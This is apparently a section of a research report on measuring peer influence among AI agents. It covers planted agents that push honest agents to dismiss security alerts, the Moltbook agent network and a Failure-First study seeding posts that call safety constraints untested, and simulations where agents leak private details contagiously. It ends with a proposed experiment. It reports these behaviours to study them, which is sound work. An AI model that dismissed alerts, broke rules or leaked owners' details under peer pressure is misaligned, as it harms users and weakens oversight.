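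Researchers who test several group sizes must also decide whether to keep the number or the share of planted agents constant. If they always plant one agent, its share falls from 10% in a group of 10 to 1% in a group of 100, and a null in the larger group may only reflect this dilution. Magistrali and Shani planted half of the agents in populations of 12, 24 and 48, and the honest agents' dismissal probability barely changed (69%, 68% and 67%). The share of planted agents evidently mattered more than their number. A company worried about a single compromised agent should still test one planted agent at each size, because that is the situation it will face.

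The length of the run should also be comparable across group sizes. In the naming game, a round has as many interactions as there are agents, so each agent gets about the same number of turns per round whatever the group's size. If researchers instead gave all groups the same total number of messages, agents in the large groups would hardly interact, and that alone could produce a null.

### Effects that appear only in small or medium-sized groups

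Testing only the largest group that a budget allows can miss harms that appear in smaller groups. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", 40% of three-agent groups settled on "White", compared with 28% of groups of ten, 2% of groups of 100 and none of the groups of 1,000. If "White" were the harmful outcome, a test with 1,000 agents would not detect it, even though small groups often produced it.

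Measures that depend on a cut-off have a similar problem, because averages fluctuate less in large groups. Suppose each honest agent independently has a 69% chance of dismissing an alert. The chance that at least 75% of them dismiss it at a given moment is about 40% with 6 honest agents but about 3% with 240. Counting such events would therefore show less harm in the larger group, even though the agents behaved identically.

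Some groups also lose the ability to agree as they grow. In the earlier *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) had groups of agents choose between two arbitrary options. In most models, agents' tendency to follow the majority weakened as the group grew. Complete agreement became very unlikely beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o, while groups of 1,000 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents could still reach it.

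A harm could be most likely in medium-sized groups. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of proposing a harmful plan, and the plan succeeds only if the whole group agrees on it. The chance that at least one agent proposes it is 5% in a group of 5, 39% in a group of 50 and 99% in a group of 500. If groups of more than 80 can't agree, the group of 50 is the most dangerous of the three, and a researcher who tested only groups of 5 and 500 could miss the problem.

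But it would be unwise to rely on large groups failing to agree. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, traced the limit on group size to how well a model reads a long list of opinions. All the models he tested recognised a strong majority, but some became worse at recognising a weak one as the list grew. When the prompt gave GPT-4o the number of agents on each side, its majority force no longer fell with group size. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 counted perfectly without this help and showed no size limit. A developer could therefore accidentally remove the limit by upgrading the model or adding a vote count to the prompt.

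### What extrapolation assumes

Testing a group as large as the one a company will deploy is often too expensive. Researchers can instead measure how single agents respond to their peers and use a model to calculate what a larger group would do. Magistrali and Shani recorded how likely honest agents were to dismiss an alert, depending on how many of their last five partners had done so. They used only rounds without planted agents, then calculated what would happen with planted agents present.

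For two, four and five planted agents, the forecasts were within 1 percentage point of the results. Forecasts from the same response curve for populations of 24 and 48 were within the 5-point margin the researchers had set in advance. The test was lenient, though, because guessing 65% every time would also have passed for the first three forecasts. In the larger populations with planted agents, the forecasts were consistently about 3 points too high. That is accurate enough to predict a moderate shift in an average, but an error of that size could lead a forecast to place a group on the wrong side of a tipping point.

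Such calculations assume that agents respond the same way in a larger group. De Marzo and colleagues checked this in their 2026 study with three models and groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the bias tended to shrink. At β = 2, where the critical bias is 0.27, a fall in the bias from 0.3 to 0.2 would mean that the smaller group always recovers but the larger one could stay misaligned. In the 2024 study, by contrast, the majority force usually weakened as groups grew. Rewording the prompt can also shift a pair across the boundary.

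Another assumption is that each agent is equally likely to meet or see any other. Real agents usually work in teams, and some are far better connected than others. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports that the network and the way agents move through it affect how conventions change. Planted agents that are harmless when spread evenly across a company could form a majority if they were concentrated in one team.

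Itkin shows why adding agents doesn't always fix this. He replaced language models with simple formulas fitted to their answers and compared the simulated group's average behaviour with that of a single average agent. When all agents reacted to the same information, the error shrank with the square root of the number of agents. When each community had its own information, everyone in a community shared the same mistake, so the error stopped shrinking as the communities grew and fell only when more communities were added.

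Even private errors don't always cancel. An agent might follow a rule 90% of the time when it reads a signal correctly, 92% when it reads it as too high and 80% when it reads it as too low. If half the agents err in each direction, the group follows the rule 86% of the time instead of 90%, even though the average reading is correct. Itkin found such a gap in one fitted response, and it was the same with 100 agents as with 3,200.

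The safest way to use these models is to make a forecast and then test it with a few runs at the largest practical size. If the forecast is for no effect, those runs need enough statistical power, and the agents' answers need room to shift on the scale. Magistrali and Shani also tried their alerts on Qwen, Gemma and Phi models, but the answers were too close to one end of the scale to calibrate a forecast. They leave open whether their results apply to those models, and don't take the lack of variation as evidence that the models resist peer influence.

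## The checks applied to one case: posts on a social network of AI agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site where only AI agents can post. It copies Reddit's layout, with communities, threaded comments, votes and a reputation score called karma. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. At regular intervals (every 30 minutes from early February), each agent downloads and follows a checklist from Moltbook, which has it read the feed and perhaps comment or post. More than 1.5 million agents registered within weeks, but *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) counted only about 121,000 that posted anything between 27 January and 9 March.

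Failure-First classified 1,497 posts from the site and concluded that agents there influence one another mainly through philosophical argument and storytelling. It then tried to produce such influence and got null results.

### Eight posts and four hypotheses

Failure-First published eight posts under an openly declared research identity to test four hypotheses:

- Agents respond differently to the same argument in philosophical, technical and narrative form. Three posts, one in each form, argued that many AI safety constraints are untested.
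- Agents respond differently to the same content in different communities.
- Naming an attack pattern makes agents more resistant to it, as an inoculation would.
- A new term can spread from agent to agent. The posts introduced "decorative constraints", meaning safeguards that look protective but that nobody has tested under attack.

Failure-First checked the results after 24, 48 and 72 hours and reported four null findings. The shift in "constraint markers" in the agents' language did not differ significantly between experimental groups (Mann-Whitney U test). The topic didn't drift into communities unrelated to security. No agent adopted any of five seeded terms. The fourth was that the programme's keyword classifier agreed with a language model on only 26.7% of 942 records, which is a measurement fault rather than a null result. None of the four findings concerns whether agents resisted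 an attack, so the inoculation hypothesis went untested.

Failure-First's reports of the experiment differ. In one, eight posts drew "zero organic engagement" in more than four days. In another, nine posts in six communities drew no upvotes and 20 comments over two weeks. Eighteen of the comments were automated spam from four accounts, one of which left seven identical advertisements. The other two were genuine, and one took up the term "decorative constraints" and proposed a test for it. The reports are compatible if "organic" excludes spam and the two genuine comments came later or on the ninth post, but Failure-First doesn't explain the difference. Its *Moltbook* project page also gives the number of experiments as four but describes five.

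Failure-First gives no group sizes for its language test on Moltbook. The groups of 5 to 12 it mentions are from its separate comparison of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training).

### Whether agents read the posts

Failure-First had no log of which agents read its posts. It had access to votes and comments, but an agent can read a post without voting or commenting.

A post could easily go unread. Wilson, Dang and colleagues ran 13 agents on Moltbook for *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) and published the agents' checklist. Each agent fetched the 25 newest posts and picked three to comment on. In the week before 25 February, agents published about 12,200 posts a day, so a post stayed among the newest 25 for about three minutes. An agent that checked the list every 30 minutes had about a 10% chance of seeing any given post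 there. The list of popular posts gave a new post little further chance of being seen, since The Decoder reported that some posts stayed at the top of it for more than 17 days.

Some Moltbook posts were not visible to others. The site publishes a post only after the agent solves a disguised arithmetic problem, and according to Wilson and colleagues, the post stays hidden if the attempt fails or expires. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 29% of posts in the week before 25 February were awaiting verification and another 11% had failed it. The 20 comments show that at least some of Failure-First's posts were visible. Checking the verification status of the rest would take minutes.

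Even a comment is weak evidence that an agent read the post. Half of all first comments on Moltbook arrived within about a minute of the post, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 64.6% of comments had no argumentative connection to the posts above them. The only good evidence of exposure on this site is a comment that responds to the post's content, and Failure-First had two such comments.

This makes the language test very hard to interpret, because nobody knows which of the agents in it had read the posts.

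### Whether the measures could register a response

The figure of 26.7% is the keyword classifier's rate of agreement with a language model, not its accuracy, because the language model could be wrong too. *About half of Moltbook posts show desire for self-improvement* withdrew the result in its title after rerunning the classification with other language models gave very different answers. Without a sample labelled by people, nobody can work out the keyword classifier's sensitivity or specificity, or how much it would shrink a real effect.

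On a further 150 posts, Failure-First's keyword patterns and a language model never assigned exactly the same set of attack classes, and in 41% of cases the two sets didn't overlap at all. An exact match is a strict standard with more than 30 classes, but such frequent lack of any overlap is a serious problem. Failure-First attributes the disagreement to the keywords detecting a style of writing, such as the use of the word "safety", instead of what a post means.

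The other measures don't depend on this classifier. Upvotes are simple to count. A text search will find a seeded term if an agent uses the exact words, but it will miss an agent that adopts the idea and words it differently.

A raw count of comments gives 20 responses, but a careful reading gives two. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists the most active commenters on Moltbook up to 8 February, and the four accounts that spammed Failure-First are all in the top seven. Together they wrote about 15% of all comments on the site, so they would probably have commented whatever the posts said. Researchers testing the effect of framing therefore have to decide beforehand which comments count.

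The timing of the checks was reasonable for comments, because only 7.5% of first comments on Moltbook took longer than a day. It is harder to defend for vocabulary, because a term has to reach an agent, stay in its memory and suit something the agent later writes, which could easily take longer than 72 hours.

### How likely silence was under any framing

If most posts on Moltbook get no response, a lack of response to these particular posts is weak evidence about them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, but Failure-First published posts, which do much better than comments.

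| Outcome | Share on Moltbook | Chance that eight independent items all have this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Comment with no upvotes | 97.3% | 80% |
| Post with no comments | 59.6% | 1.6% |
| Post with no upvotes | 53.9% | 0.7% |
| Post with neither | 45.8% | 0.2% |

If the eight posts were typical and independent, the figures for posts make it surprising that none received a response. Someone who used the figure for comments instead would conclude that this result was normal.

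The eight posts probably weren't independent, because they came from one account. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that an author's karma predicted engagement better than anything else they measured, and a new account has little or none. If the intraclass correlation between posts by the same author is 0.3, the chance that all eight get no upvotes rises from 0.7% to about 12%.

The right base rate also depends on the date and length of the post. Around 5 February, when Moltbook told agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours, the number of posts rose sharply and the share that received any comment fell from 90% to 32%. Over the whole period, 17% of posts of up to ten words drew a response, compared with 85% of posts of more than 500 words.

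An unpopular topic is a less likely explanation. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that 28.7% of posts in the first nine days touched on safety, and that these posts had a higher average score than the rest (93.5 against 49.1). A few very high scores could have raised that average, so it doesn't show how a typical safety post did.

Judging the number of genuine responses requires a separate base rate. About 40% of posts got a comment, and about 35% of comments had some connection to the post. If a post that gets any comments gets one or two, then roughly 14% to 24% of posts receive a relevant comment. At that rate, nine posts would attract about one or two relevant comments, and Failure-First's nine attracted two. By this rough estimate, the response was ordinary for Moltbook. Only the lack of any upvotes was unusual, and the account's low standing could explain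 much of that.

Li and colleagues got a similar result with their own posts. They published 45 posts written as if by a newcomer asking which agents to follow or which posts to read. Thirty got no comments, and only one got recommendations that pointed to real accounts or posts, even though asking a direct question ought to make a reply more likely.

### What eight posts can rule out

With no upvotes on eight posts, the exact upper 95% bound on the true rate is 31%. This is below the site's average of 46%, which is some evidence that posts like these from this account did worse than usual. However, this evidence is about the eight posts as a group, and Failure-First's hypotheses were about differences between them.

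The framing experiment had one post in each form. For a single post without an upvote, the upper bound on the chance of an upvote is 95%. The result is therefore compatible with philosophical framing earning upvotes nearly every time and technical framing almost never, or the reverse. With one post per arm, no test that treats posts as the unit can reach significance. A test that treated agents or comments as the unit could produce a p-value, but it couldn't separate the effect of the framing from the effects of everything else about each post, such as its title and when it went up.

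A reliable test on Moltbook would need far more than eight posts. If 46% of posts with one framing get an upvote, detecting a rise to 66% with another framing takes about 93 independent posts per framing, and detecting a rise to 56% takes about 390. If 14% get a relevant comment, detecting a rise to 28% takes about 130 per framing. These posts should come from many different accounts, but Moltbook allows each person only one agent. Hundreds of test posts would also add to the high volume of posts that pushed the first eight out of view.

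The null result on vocabulary can't be turned into an adoption rate, because nobody knows how many agents read about decorative constraints. The one genuine comment that used the term is weak evidence that it spread, since an agent can hardly discuss a post about decorative constraints without mentioning them. Better evidence would be the same agent using the term later in a thread of its own, or a third agent starting to use it.

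The dose was also tiny, at eight posts in two weeks on a site with 12,200 posts a day, or about one post in 21,000. Spreading a word may take a much smaller dose than overturning a convention did in the naming games described earlier, but we can't infer from a null result at this dose what would happen if half the posts in an agent's feed promoted the same idea.

So the Failure-First experiments give little evidence for or against any of the four hypotheses, because the exposure was unknown, one of the instruments was faulty, and each arm was too small for a comparison. Security researchers have got agents on Moltbook to act on posts, as The Decoder reported, so influence is possible there.

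### Little adaptation on Moltbook, eight times the leaks in a simulation

Two larger studies seem to disagree about whether agents on such a site affect each other. Li and colleagues used the real site, with 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments. They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that they could measure how similar two posts were. They then ran three tests:

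- They split each agent's posts into an earlier and a later half. The later posts were no closer on average to the typical Moltbook post.
- They took ten consecutive posts by an agent and compared the best-scoring three with the worst-scoring three. The agent's next ten posts moved no closer to the successful ones than they did after the researchers shuffled the scores at random.
- They compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later ones were no more similar to that post, and a comparison with random posts from the same day gave much the same result.

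In *Got a Secret?* (listed in the conference programme as *Does Safety Molt?*), Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) built a simulated version of Moltbook with 2,533 agents running on three OpenAI models. Each agent held a profile of an invented person, with about 97 details on matters such as health, money and work. Over 25 simulated days the agents wrote about 111,000 posts and replies, and a language model checked each one for private details. The next reply in a thread leaked private details 12.8% of the time after a reply that leaked, and 1.6% of the time after one that didn't. Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that leaking is contagious.

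Much of the disagreement could come from what the researchers measured. An embedding of a whole post mostly reflects its topic, so it might barely change if an agent started leaking its owner's details, or picked up a way of cheating, while writing about the same topics as before. Averaging over 20 posts dilutes the effect further. If one of the 20 imitates the other agent's post and has a similarity of 0.6 to it, while the other 19 stay at 0.2, the average rises by only 0.02. Li and colleagues report that the distributions centre on zero and largely overlap with the baselines, but they set no margin within which a change would count as none.

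The time span differs too. When an agent in the simulation replies to a leak, the leak is in its prompt. Li and colleagues looked for changes that lasted through an agent's next 20 posts, by which time the agent might no longer have had the original post in memory. Both results would be right if agents copied what was in their prompt and then forgot it.

Part of the null result on Moltbook may have arisen because agents didn't see their scores and so couldn't adapt to them. Until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for agents to look at the responses to their own posts, and Li and colleagues' data end on 8 February. Many posts also have no votes, so the "best" and "worst" of ten may differ only by chance. The shuffled scores are a good check against a false positive, but they can't make up for missing feedback.

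The result from the simulation has the opposite weakness. Nobody randomly assigned agents to post after a reply that leaked, and leak rates varied by community, from under 2% to over 16% in the one for introductions. In introduction threads, one leak often follows another because of the subject.

Differences between communities could produce the published eightfold difference even if agents didn't influence each other. Suppose 9% of replies appear in communities where 16% of replies leak, and the rest appear in communities where 0.4% do. Suppose also that every agent ignores what the others write. The chance of a leak is then about 13% after a leaking reply and 1.6% after a clean one, which matches the published result almost exactly. These shares are invented, so the calculation doesn't show that influence was absent.

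Priyanshu and colleagues could check this with their existing data by shuffling the order of replies within each thread. If a leak is just as likely to be next to another leak after shuffling, the thread's subject or its participants explain the pattern. If it is less likely, replies depend on the ones just before them, as contagion predicts.

They also ran an experiment that fits the question better. They froze the simulated site and placed one agent at a time in it, at five levels of exposure. The lowest level had no planted posts, and for the others they planted posts with private details in one, three, five or all of the communities, with enough upvotes to put them at the top. They ran 7,000 trials with seven models, but they report the results by model, profile and whether the agent had an instruction to protect privacy, not by level of exposure. The instruction cut GPT-5's leaking messages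 from 2,296 to 482 and GPT-5 mini's only from 2,889 to 2,194, but this doesn't show whether peers mattered. A breakdown by exposure level would be much better evidence of influence than the eightfold difference.

Li and colleagues have good evidence that agents on Moltbook didn't drift towards each other's topics, but neither study settles whether agents there copy each other's unsafe behaviour.

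### Whether observation would work better

Failure-First concluded from its null results that multi-agent safety "may require observational methods more than interventional ones", because the patterns it had seen in the 1,497 posts came from agents interacting on their own and its experiments couldn't reproduce them.

This is partly right. Observers can study thousands of agents in conditions that no experimenter would have thought to create. They also found the base rates needed to interpret the eight posts. Researchers' posts may also differ from what agents normally respond to. Failure-First cites another agent's post on "aesthetic failure modes", which attracted steady engagement while Failure-First's own got none. But that is a single post, chosen because it did well, from an account with a different history.

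Agents can behave alike without influencing each other, because they may run on the same model, follow the same checklist or have the same default personality file. When Wilson and colleagues changed only the personality file, the average length of an agent's messages ranged from 9 to 261 words. When they changed only the model, the average rose from 92 words to as many as 216. Two agents that had never interacted but had the same file and model would therefore write in similar ways, and an observer who saw one post after the other could mistake the similarity for imitation.

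Changes to shared instructions are even more misleading because they affect many agents at once. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. When it rewrote the checklist and told agents not to post just because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. Suppose a new checklist contains a phrase that 30% of agents begin to repeat. Almost all of them will soon have seen another agent use it, so a researcher who compares agents before and after they first saw the phrase will find a large jump in its use, even though none of them learned it from a peer.

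Shared ownership causes the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as matching names or duplicate text, in 13.7% of agents. One operation posted the same text 2,411 times under 136 names. If each name were counted as a separate agent, the text would look like an idea spreading rapidly.

Observers can deal with some of this. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instructions to date six changes, so they could compare behaviour before and after each one. But on 25 February, Moltbook changed its verification rules and relaxed its advice on following other agents at the same time, so nobody can tell which change caused the 160% rise in posts that followed. The evidence that agents ignore advice until it becomes a step in the checklist is also thin for upvoting. After the checklist told agents to upvote what they enjoyed, the share of comments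 with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with one fell slightly.

Observation also wouldn't solve Failure-First's measurement problem. Its analysis of the 1,497 posts relied heavily on the keyword classifier, and the paper says its observational coding needs to be checked again. If anything, the classifier matters more in the observational analysis, because an experiment can at least use simple counts of votes and words.

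These null results don't show that experiments are the wrong method, because each arm had only one post and few agents may have read it. Observation is good for finding behaviors to test and learning how common they are. To tell whether agents are influencing each other or just responding to shared prompts, researchers need to control which agents see which posts, which is easier on a private copy of the site.

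### A follow-up that could decide the matter

Suppose researchers want to know whether reading posts that belittle safety rules makes agents break a rule more often, and whether philosophical framing has a stronger effect than technical framing. They run many closed communities of ten agents each on their own server. No agent can see another community, so each community counts as one unit.

At every session, the server puts 25 posts directly into each agent's prompt and saves the prompt, so there is a record of which posts the agent received. The researchers supply 20 of the 25 posts in every arm, matched for length, apparent author and number of upvotes. The arms differ in how many of those 20 belittle the rules, and the rest of the 20 are neutral posts on similar topics.

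After five simulated days, each agent gets a private task with a rule it could benefit from breaking, such as not revealing its owner's details. The researchers choose a task on which about 30% of agents broke the rule in the pilot, so the rate has room to fall if the posts make agents less likely to break it. After the task, they ask a copy of each agent what the posts said.

The positive control uses posts that show other agents breaking the rule and gaining from it. In the pilot, the researchers adjust these posts until they raise rule-breaking by about 15 points, so that the control is not much stronger than the effects the researchers want to detect.

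Before the main runs, the researchers register a margin of ±10 points. They also register the main comparison, which is between the neutral arm and the arm with 20 philosophical posts, and fix the classifier. The sample size then follows in three steps:

- An equivalence test with 80% power needs about 360 independent agents per arm when 30% break the rule.
- Agents in a community influence each other. If the intraclass correlation is 0.1, the design effect for groups of ten is 1.9, and each arm needs about 690 agents in 69 communities.
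- The classifier makes mistakes. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, a 10-point effect shows up as 8 points, so the researchers test against ±8. This raises the number to about 105 communities per arm.

| Arm | Posts of this kind among the 25 | Communities |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20 | 105 |
| Philosophical, low dose | 1 | 105 |
| Philosophical, medium dose | 5 | 105 |
| Philosophical, high dose | 20 | 105 |
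| Technical, high dose | 20 | 105 |
| Positive control | 20 | 50 |

That makes 575 communities and 5,750 agents, a little over twice as many agents as Priyanshu and colleagues simulated, but for a fifth of the time. The positive control needs fewer communities because it only has to show a 15-point effect. These numbers are for one model, and a claim about a second model would need a second set of runs. If the pilot gives an intraclass correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.1, each full arm needs about 204 communities.

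If the positive control shows no effect, the researchers should repair the experiment before they interpret anything else. If the control does show an effect and the 90% interval for the high dose lies within the margin, they can say that a feed dominated by such posts changes rule-breaking by less than 10 points in this model, over five days and in groups of ten. If the high dose has an effect and the medium dose doesn't, a further arm with 10 or 12 posts would show whether the effect grows gradually or appears only above a threshold.
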